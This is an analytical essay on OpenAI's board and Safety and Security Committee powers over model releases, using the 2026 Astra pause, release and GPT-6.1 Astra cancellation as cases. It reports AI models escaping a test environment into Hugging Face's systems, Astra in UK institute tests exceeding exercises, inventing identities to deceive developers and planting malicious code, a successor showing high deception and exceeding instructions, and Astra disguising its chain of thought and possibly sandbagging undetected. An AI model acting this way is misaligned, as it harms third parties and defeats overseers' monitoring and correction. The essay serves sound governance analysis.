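OpenAI Group PBC now runs the business. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, and it has its own board, which the foundation appoints. OpenAI lists eight directors of the foundation: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, notes that the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, who chairs the SSC.

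Although the two boards overlap heavily, which one holds the reversal right could matter in a close vote. Kolter, who chairs the committee and is likely to know the evidence well, can vote on the foundation's board but only observe OpenAI Group's. Directors also have more job security on the foundation's board, because no shareholder can remove them. OpenAI Group's shareholders can dismiss its directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of them in any twelve months. An OpenAI Group director who voted to withdraw a popular model could therefore lose their seat.

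OpenAI's definitions suggest that the right belongs to the foundation's board. In Appendix B, the "Board" is the body that the SSC is part of. The SSC stayed with the nonprofit in the restructuring, and in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 OpenAI calls it a committee "of the board of directors of the OpenAI Foundation".

If "the Board" meant the directors of OpenAI Group, two adjacent sentences would have one board's committee collecting information for a different board's oversight, which is an odd reading. The argument for it is that the chief executive now runs OpenAI Group, and a company's directors can normally overrule its chief executive. Under Delaware law, OpenAI Group's directors have that power whatever Appendix B means.

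Enforcing a reversal is the harder problem for the foundation's board. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit managed the company through the entities it controlled. Now it holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors and block certain actions, such as changing the company's mission or selling its main assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) does not list the release of a model among those actions. If the foundation's board reversed a release and OpenAI Group refused to comply, the board could either replace the company's directors, most of whom also sit on the foundation's board, or act through the SSC.

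### What the attorneys general secured for the committee

OpenAI restructured only after the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object. Both obtained commitments about the SSC in return. California's agreement is a signed memorandum that ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court resolves disputes about it.

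Under the memorandum, the SSC must be a committee of the nonprofit, not of OpenAI Group. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model has passed the applicable risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power and describes the SSC as "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

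According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release. This largely settles whether the committee could do so without the full board, which Appendix B left open. The memorandum also traces the committee's authority to a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's directors gave on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the delay authority. The directors had therefore delegated at least some of their powers by resolution, in a document that OpenAI has apparently never published.

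It is less clear whether the committee can withdraw a model that people are already using. "Halting the release" most naturally refers to a launch that has not happened yet. But the committee would have a good argument that withdrawal is one of the "mitigation measures" it may require.

The memorandum also requires the foundation and OpenAI Group to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If "approval" is meant strictly, a model cannot launch until the committee agrees, which would be the opposite of how the beta framework worked.

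But the contract must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and the practice OpenAI had publicly described consisted of briefings and a power to delay. Either the company had been seeking the committee's approval without announcing it, or "effective" means that the committee can refuse and its silence counts as consent. The second seems more likely, because a committee whose consent was always necessary would hardly need a separate power to halt releases. The contract might show which is right, but OpenAI has to give it only to the attorney general.

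The chair of the SSC must sit on the foundation's board and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything its directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. This restores some of the routine information that OpenAI removed from the framework in April 2025. But only the chair receives this information, and he learns nothing extra if Leadership doesn't inform the company's directors either.

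The table sets out who can now act on a release decision.

| Body | What it can do | Source of the power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's board | Reverse the decision or order a different course | Appendix B | No stated means of making OpenAI Group comply, short of replacing its directors or using the SSC |
| The SSC | Require safety measures or halt the release | The consent of September 2024 and the commitments to the attorneys general | Can demand more caution but cannot order a release |
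| OpenAI Group's board | Overrule the chief executive | Delaware corporate law | May consider only the mission on safety and security matters |

Before a launch, the committee's power duplicates the reversal right and is stronger, because a state can go to court if OpenAI takes that power away. The reversal right is broader, since it also covers decisions to hold a model back and clearly applies after a launch. Neither attorney general's document mentions the reversal right or the Preparedness Framework, and the Californian memorandum states that it contains all the agreed terms, so California could not use it to enforce Appendix B.

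The distinction between the SSC and the full board may also have become less important in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to both its board and the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. If the SSC kept its four members from September 2024 and the foundation's board did not otherwise change, SSC members now hold five of that board's nine votes and could reverse a decision at a full board meeting without persuading anyone else. The same five people would have three of the seven votes on OpenAI Group's board.

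Not For Private Gain considered the committee's approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but doubted whether the directors would use it effectively, given their financial incentives. The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, and will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company's charter requires committee members to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. This requirement helps, but a director could still sincerely believe that a richer foundation serves the mission better.

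The campaigners also argue that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The directors owe the nonprofit duties of loyalty and care, and the states supervise charities. These duties are the closest thing in the 2025 arrangements to an obligation to use the power to reverse safety decisions. They would be hard to enforce this way, because courts generally defer to directors who have informed themselves and acted in good faith. An attorney general would need evidence of a conflict of interest or serious neglect, and disagreement about a model's risk would not be enough.

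Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. His objection is to how the directors have behaved, so wording their powers better would not answer it.

### The Frontier Governance Framework and Appendix B

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of the earlier one to specific legal obligations.

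The document also gives a role to a third board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", but OpenAI does not give them the reversal right. OpenAI promises to present material updates of the document to them and to the SSC "for oversight", but does not promise to seek their approval. The foundation's full board has no role in the document.

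The new document also sets out when a model may be deployed, but not who decides. It refers readers to Appendix B for "additional detail about our deployment governance". That reference may now give the reversal right, which began as a voluntary promise, some force under Californian law.

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. It applies in full to developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

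A developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The penalty is small for a company worth about $500 billion, the value implied by the foundation's stake, but a public finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules might harm the company more than the fine.

SB 53 does not require any company to let its directors reverse a release. OpenAI could have met the governance requirement with a process that did not involve a board. If OpenAI has a legal duty to maintain the reversal right, it is because the company published that right in its framework.

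It is debatable whether it did so. The statute defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI wrote that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices. Without Appendix B, the new document would also leave out who decides on a deployment, a fairly basic part of internal governance.

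On the other side, OpenAI specifically designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the California law. It reserved the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. The reference to "additional detail" also sounds more like a suggestion for further reading than a statement that Appendix B is part of the document. OpenAI's argument is probably the stronger one, but only slightly.

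California could also act without settling that question, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk", whether or not they appear in its framework. OpenAI tells the public that its board may reverse safety decisions. If the directors had secretly given up that power, the statement would be false, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake about which board holds the right would probably be exempt.

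### A duty to have the right and a duty to use it

Even if Appendix B is part of the legal framework, OpenAI can comply with it without the board ever reversing a decision, because under Appendix B the board "may" do so "where necessary". Suppose the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises against a release, Leadership goes ahead, and the directors read the evidence and decide not to intervene. They have complied with Appendix B, even if the model later causes harm. If the directors instead vote to withdraw the model and Leadership keeps it running, OpenAI has broken its own rules.

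"May" usually means the board has a choice, and OpenAI left the board to judge what is necessary, though a lawyer for the state might argue that "where necessary" obliges it to act once a reversal becomes necessary.

The preceding sentence of Appendix B is firmer because it promises the SSC visibility into processes. The state would have a much clearer case if Leadership hid its safety procedures from the committee than if the board failed to act. If Appendix B has legal force, it therefore protects the committee's access to information better than it protects the public from a passive board.

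SB 53 also gives directors a new source of information. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks report serious dangers or violations of the law anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The reports probably go to the board of OpenAI Group or a subsidiary, not the foundation's, because the law refers to the developer's own directors. If they go to OpenAI Group's board, the SSC's chair should see them too, because he is entitled to the safety information its directors receive. A quarterly report will often arrive too late to affect a launch, but it could prompt the directors to reconsider a model already in use.

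OpenAI can also change the text. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a change can take effect before the public learns of it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification." Deleting the board's power to overrule the chief executive would surely be material, but the rule applies only if Appendix B is part of the framework.

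The reversal right is easier to remove than the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority, but that promise does not cover the full board's right. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover it. OpenAI has promised to present updates to the Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC, but changes to Appendix B go through SAG and Leadership.

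OpenAI plans to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Its announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the board's powers. If the new version drops Appendix B or uses it for another subject, then until OpenAI also updates the Frontier Governance Framework, that document will refer readers to rules that no longer exist.

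## Astra in August and September 2026: a pause, a release and a cancellation

OpenAI promised to rewrite the Preparedness Framework while it was handling the first model to reach the framework's highest level. On 7 August 2026 it slowed work on Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, and on 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Of the three decisions, OpenAI has explained most clearly who made the one to release Astra. It says Leadership decided on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and it does not mention the directors.

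### The pause in August

On Friday 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. A model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

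OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It also delayed the release. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

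On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explained that the company had paused training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. The pause followed an incident earlier in the summer in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident. In early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance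 security". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. It also connected the pause with the framework's rule for Critical models, but that connection is looser than the article suggests.

OpenAI would therefore probably have paused some training even if Astra's results had been unremarkable. The possible Critical rating added requirements, including monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

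OpenAI used "we" in both August announcements and did not identify who made the decisions. If OpenAI followed the 2025 revision, SAG reached the conclusion on 6 August and Leadership approved the pause. Neither announcement mentions SAG, the board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The directors almost certainly knew about Astra's test results before its release, because OpenAI had told the public about them 27 days earlier. They may not have heard about GPT-4o's results before its launch in May 2024. With Astra, the SSC had time to demand the evidence, question the testers and meet more than once. It had far less time than in one of the two hypothetical cases in the 2023 beta framework, in which OpenAI had six months' warning of a model with critical cybersecurity risk.

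In principle, the directors could also have ordered OpenAI to resume the paused work, but they had no obvious reason to. More realistically, the SSC could have demanded that all work on Astra stop. OpenAI did not say in August whether the committee had considered this.

OpenAI also gave its staff a way to stop individual training runs quickly. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A committee of outside directors cannot act that fast, but it can review the rules on what sets off an alarm and who has to respond.

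### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI had reorganised the staff who produce such findings about a week before it announced the Astra results. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in other teams. On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

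TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not dispute that separate senior people now handle separate subjects. The two accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. TNW also reports that Scandinaro, who had joined OpenAI from its rival Anthropic in February, stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had left in July.

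The reorganisation matters for the board because SAG, Leadership and the directors all depend on the test results. Appendix B does not mention the Preparedness team, so OpenAI could have disbanded the team without breaking the appendix's rules or asking the board. SAG still needs a report on each frontier model's capabilities, but the directors can no longer tell from the framework who writes it.

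TNW makes a fair argument for spreading the work out. A central team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed", while specialists who sit with the engineers may get a problem fixed sooner. The drawback is that those specialists then work in the teams that ship the product, and no single team sees all the risks together. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain still sees them all. The directors therefore have one obvious person to ask, but much of the evidence they might want comes from people who report to the same executive.

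The Astra finding is evidence against the most alarming view of the new arrangement. Whoever ran the tests recognised a possible Critical capability within days, and OpenAI acted on it the next morning. But the whole company was already worried about cybersecurity that summer, and the old team may have prepared the tests. A risk that gets less attention, and that no product team has a reason to look for, would be a harder test.

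### The rules for a Critical model

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI required safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". It had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

| The 2025 revision | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
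|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Promised an update on 18 August; designated Astra Critical on 1 September |
| Development must halt until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | Paused work on Astra that did not meet its new requirements; continued other work |
| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Encrypted copies of the model, isolated its workloads, monitored its use of tools and tested its alignment before wider internal use |
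| Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September; released the model on 3 September |

OpenAI apparently did not publish the update before it designated Astra as Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was still preparing another version. When OpenAI made the designation two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 revision.

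There is little sign of a new version in the autumn either. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework between 7 October and 9 November, although it lists an update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains the company's precautions from training to deployment. OpenAI had said the revised framework would bring these precautions together, but it gave the November document a different name.

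OpenAI had only expected to update the framework first, so it did not break a promise. But if it had written its standard for Critical models a year earlier, SAG could have measured Astra against requirements that predated any launch plan, and the directors could have reviewed the standard before a release depended on their answer. Instead, OpenAI wrote most of the requirements and judged Astra against them within a few weeks.

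Whether OpenAI obeyed the rule on halting development depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI could argue that the rule requires a halt only until it has specified the safeguards, and that it had done so by 1 September, having only suspected Critical capability until then. It could add that it published the main safeguards on 7 August, in the same announcement as the warning.

OpenAI continued some Astra work after it could no longer rule out Critical capability, while it was still defining its security requirements. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation, it also restarted the paused large training run for future versions of Astra. A stricter reader would object, but I think OpenAI's reading is defensible because it restarted the run only after it had put the new requirements in place. However, the framework sets no minimum standard for those requirements,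 so leadership decides when they are good enough unless the directors intervene.

### OpenAI's case for the release

OpenAI's tests showed why the company took Astra seriously. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's experts asked the model to break into a widely used browser without giving it technical advice. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

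Irregular, an outside security firm, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. However, Astra did not break into any fully hardened target, so the Critical rating may have been slightly cautious.

OpenAI argued on 1 September that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", partly because most customers cannot use the abilities that made the model Critical. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time when given prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Automated monitors check conversations and can block dangerous answers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky.

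Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first. When OpenAI asked for code showing how to exploit a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. Four outside organisations looked for ways round the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new ways round the safeguards, and the company added protections against them.

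OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. It gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a vulnerable system outside the assignment as a tempting shortcut. At the highest effort setting, Sol attacked that system in 55% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated about 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times.

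The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of those runs, it invented identities to deceive software developers and tried to slip malicious code into their projects. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it went beyond the exercise in 2 of 500 runs. According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the institute later reported that Astra attacked more often than previous OpenAI models.

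OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to attack outside targets, while the institute's tests suggest that it is more likely to. The tests used different situations, which could explain the conflicting results. Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and it might behave better or worse when it believes its surroundings are real. Apollo Research, which had three days to test the model for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

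Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Users can sometimes tell a model how to write this reasoning, for example in alternating capitals. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, Astra followed 61% of such instructions and Sol followed 16%, which suggests Astra could also disguise its reasoning more easily. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly underperformed in a test, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

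OpenAI replies that Astra mostly evaded the monitors when testers told it to, and that the main protection is the model's good behaviour rather than monitoring. That's reasonable, but it relies heavily on tests that Astra often recognised as tests. OpenAI's safety case seems to me considerably stronger on misuse by customers than on attacks by the model itself. The British institute did not have time to finish testing how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. A director with doubts could have asked for a delay until the institute finished, without claiming that the model was unsafe.

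According to OpenAI's system card, an internal Safeguards Report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. SAG's recommendation was almost certainly favourable. Leadership made the decision, but OpenAI did not specify whether that meant Altman himself.

OpenAI did not mention the SSC or the board in that passage, or in its posts of 1 and 3 September, though after the release of o1 in 2024 it disclosed that both had reviewed the safety results. The committee very probably received a briefing on Astra, because OpenAI had promised one for every major release and Astra was its first Critical model. Whether the committee's members also had to agree to the launch depends on how strict their approval right is.

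### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to keep building on the same underlying model while working on these faults.

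Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but that does not show she made it. Jackson attributes the decision to the company as a whole and does not discuss what SAG recommended or whether the directors took part.

The decision may not have fallen under the Preparedness Framework. The 2025 revision sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for deception or exceeding instructions. A model could be very deceptive and still fall below High in all three categories, and OpenAI might then cancel it because it was an unreliable product.

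But GPT-6.1 Astra was probably not such a model. It was the planned successor to a model with Critical cyber capability, so it very likely had that capability too. OpenAI has to prevent a Critical model from launching attacks on its own initiative, and it relies mainly on the model's alignment to do so. If Astra deceived people and overstepped its instructions, SAG could hardly have advised that the risk of unauthorised attacks was low enough. On this reasoning, the framework would have barred the release indirectly, even though it does not track deception. SAG was also supposed to review any frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, whatever its faults.

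The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI describes as overlapping with the Preparedness Framework, offers another route because it also covers loss of control and manipulation.

The classification made little practical difference in September, since the directors were unlikely to order the release of a model that the head of safety had publicly called deceptive. It would matter more if Leadership wanted to release a deceptive model that was below High in every tracked category. Someone could then dispute whether the reversal right applied, so the SSC's power to halt a release would be safer to use.

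A bigger problem for the directors is that OpenAI has not published the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. GPT-6 Astra had cleared whatever bar applied three weeks earlier, despite the British results. The successor may well have been much worse, as Jain's description suggests, but without a written standard, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same test to both models. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also promised not to accept further losses in its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that they are aligned, but it did not say where the limit was. The SSC might achieve more by getting Leadership to write these limits down than by arguing over one release at a time.

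### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit for the cancellation, which came the day before its annual developer conference. But he found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argued that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its own models and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Any private company also has a financial interest in releasing the best model available, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

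He expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a publicity stunt. He answered that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so OpenAI had reason to expect the announcement to hurt it. This argument is fairly persuasive, but it shows only that OpenAI was sincere on this occasion.

Jackson's argument concerns decisions to release a model, so the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September is a better example than the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, OpenAI weighed conflicting evidence about a Critical model and had a strong commercial reason to find the safeguards sufficient. A company does not need permission to keep a product off the market, and nobody would want a regulator to force the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

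OpenAI's defenders could reply that its executives did not have final authority, because the SSC can halt a release and its members must put the mission first. Jackson does not consider this reply. It is a serious one in principle, and the nonprofit board exists largely to provide that check on executives. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had disclosed what the committee did about Astra in August and September.

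Even an ideal board could restrain only OpenAI. Jackson worried that Anthropic might take advantage of any delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were further behind, had an even stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training, according to Axios. It reasoned that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. OpenAI's directors would have to consider the same argument before stopping a model.

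Government review has problems of its own. In August 2026 the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, but Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. A regulator would also need enough time and expertise to test a model properly, and the British institute ran short of time when testing Astra. It still found the simulated attacks on outside targets before the launch, and OpenAI published them in the system card on release day. The institute could report its findings but had no power to make OpenAI delay the release.

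## Whether the board has ever reversed a decision

No public document or testimony shows OpenAI's board reversing a safety decision since the company announced this right in December 2023. But the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has held models back. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

### Kolter's two answers

Six months before he testified, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

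On 12 May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

Nobody has disclosed which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The models can't have included GPT-4o, which launched before the committee existed, or Astra, because Kolter testified almost three months before OpenAI paused work on it. The first o1 models are unlikely too, because OpenAI announced the committee's delay authority four days after releasing them. The delays therefore probably happened in the roughly 20 months between September 2024 and May 2026.

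OpenAI had an interest in this testimony because Musk accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and evidence of an active safety committee helped rebut that charge. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI, but the verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of Kolter's testimony. Still, he testified under oath and made a specific claim that the committee's records could contradict.

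The informal delays may reveal more than the two formal ones. A request for data can delay a model only if OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review, so OpenAI apparently did not treat the committee's silence as consent on those occasions. This supports the stricter reading of the "effective approval right" in the 2025 agreement with California, under which a model cannot launch until the committee agrees. But Leadership may have waited out of courtesy, or because it expected a director with an unanswered question to ask for a formal delay.

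### Whether a delay counts as a reversal

The Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse decisions that Leadership has already made. Kolter described requests from a committee, which Leadership may have received before it made any decision. If Leadership had already approved a release and then postponed it at the committee's request, the practical effect was the same as a reversal, but formally Leadership changed its own decision.

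"Request" is also a mild word for a committee that can halt a release. Kolter may have been tactful, or the committee may never have had to give an order because Leadership agreed each time.

The other testimony at the trial contains no known example of a reversal. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, was one of three witnesses whose evidence suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the foundation's board and the company's, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a full account of OpenAI's governance.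 But he leads the board that holds the reversal right, and he did not mention its oversight of safety in his answer.

More evidence may come from OpenAI's own publications. The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in that report when and how the committee had delayed releases. The group also wants OpenAI to publish the written consent of September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and a prospectus would have to describe the company's governance, but not individual safety decisions.

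### What silence proves

OpenAI has no stated duty to publish a reversal, and one made before a launch would look to outsiders like an ordinary delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the delay to concerns among the company's researchers, and the head of safety systems explained it. OpenAI could have made the same announcement if the committee had asked for the delay.

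How strongly public silence suggests that the board has never reversed a decision depends on how likely a reversal was to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the board has reversed at least one decision, and that such a reversal would have had a 20% chance of becoming public. Hearing of no reversal should lower the initial estimate only to about 17%. If a reversal would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 2%.

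The public might never learn that the board had stopped a launch in advance. The withdrawal of a major model would be harder to hide, because millions of users would notice within hours and a dispute between the directors and the chief executive would probably leak. Even then, outsiders might not learn who gave the order. The absence of public reports is therefore decent evidence that the board has never pulled a major model from the public against Sam Altman's wishes, but very weak evidence about decisions before launch.

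Each possible history would leave different traces.

| Possible history | What it would leave in the record | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The directors never needed to reverse a decision | Minutes showing that they read the evidence and agreed, or that Leadership changed its plans first | Kolter's testimony about delays and requests for data |
| The board reversed a decision quietly | A recorded vote or an order to Leadership, and a launch that slipped without a full explanation | No vote or order; some late launches that would fit |
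| The board never seriously considered a reversal | Briefings with few questions, and no discussion of overruling Leadership | Taylor's description of the nonprofit; no minutes |

Kolter's testimony fits the first history best, because it suggests that the committee raised its concerns early enough for Leadership to change course without a vote of the full board. The last history could also be true of the other directors, since an active committee gives them little reason to consider overruling anyone. A quiet reversal is possible, but it would be odd for the full board to overrule Leadership over a launch that the committee could have delayed by asking.

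### Influence without use

The board's power to reverse decisions can affect behaviour even if the board never uses it. A chief executive who expects the directors to object to a rushed release may order more tests before they ask, so the minutes would record no reversal.

The early cases offer little evidence that the board's right to reverse decisions made OpenAI more cautious. OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's final tests into about a week, five months after publishing that right, and Altman reportedly went ahead with o1 despite objections when the board's safety committee already existed. OpenAI was more cautious in 2026, when it paused some work on Astra and held back its successor. By then, however, its models had broken into another company's systems and governments were paying attention, and either could explain the caution without any influence from the board.

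The board's power to reverse decisions may have deterred Leadership from proposing some releases, but almost any record would fit that argument. A more useful version predicts that if Leadership takes this power seriously, it will consult the directors before a launch and yield to them without a fight. Kolter described roughly that, but the committee's authority to delay releases is probably the reason, since that is the power Leadership actually encountered.

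### The cost of overruling the chief executive

The directors also know how Altman's firing in November 2023 ended. They might conclude that overruling him is not worth the risk, even if their right to do so is clear.

The two formal delays are the best evidence against this worry. The committee asked OpenAI to delay models, OpenAI's leaders did not resist, and no crisis followed. Confidentiality probably helped, because leaders can give way more easily in private and employees cannot organise against a decision they have not heard about. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether the committee asked for enough.

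But nobody pushed back in these cases, so they don't show what the directors would do if Altman refused, or if they wanted to withdraw a model that customers relied on. By then the dispute would be public, and the directors would need a majority of the full board.

According to Not For Private Gain, the foundation added two directors in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. If nobody has left the board or the committee, SSC members now hold five of eleven votes instead of five of nine. For a majority, they would need to persuade one of the six other directors, who include Altman, Vélez and Vince.

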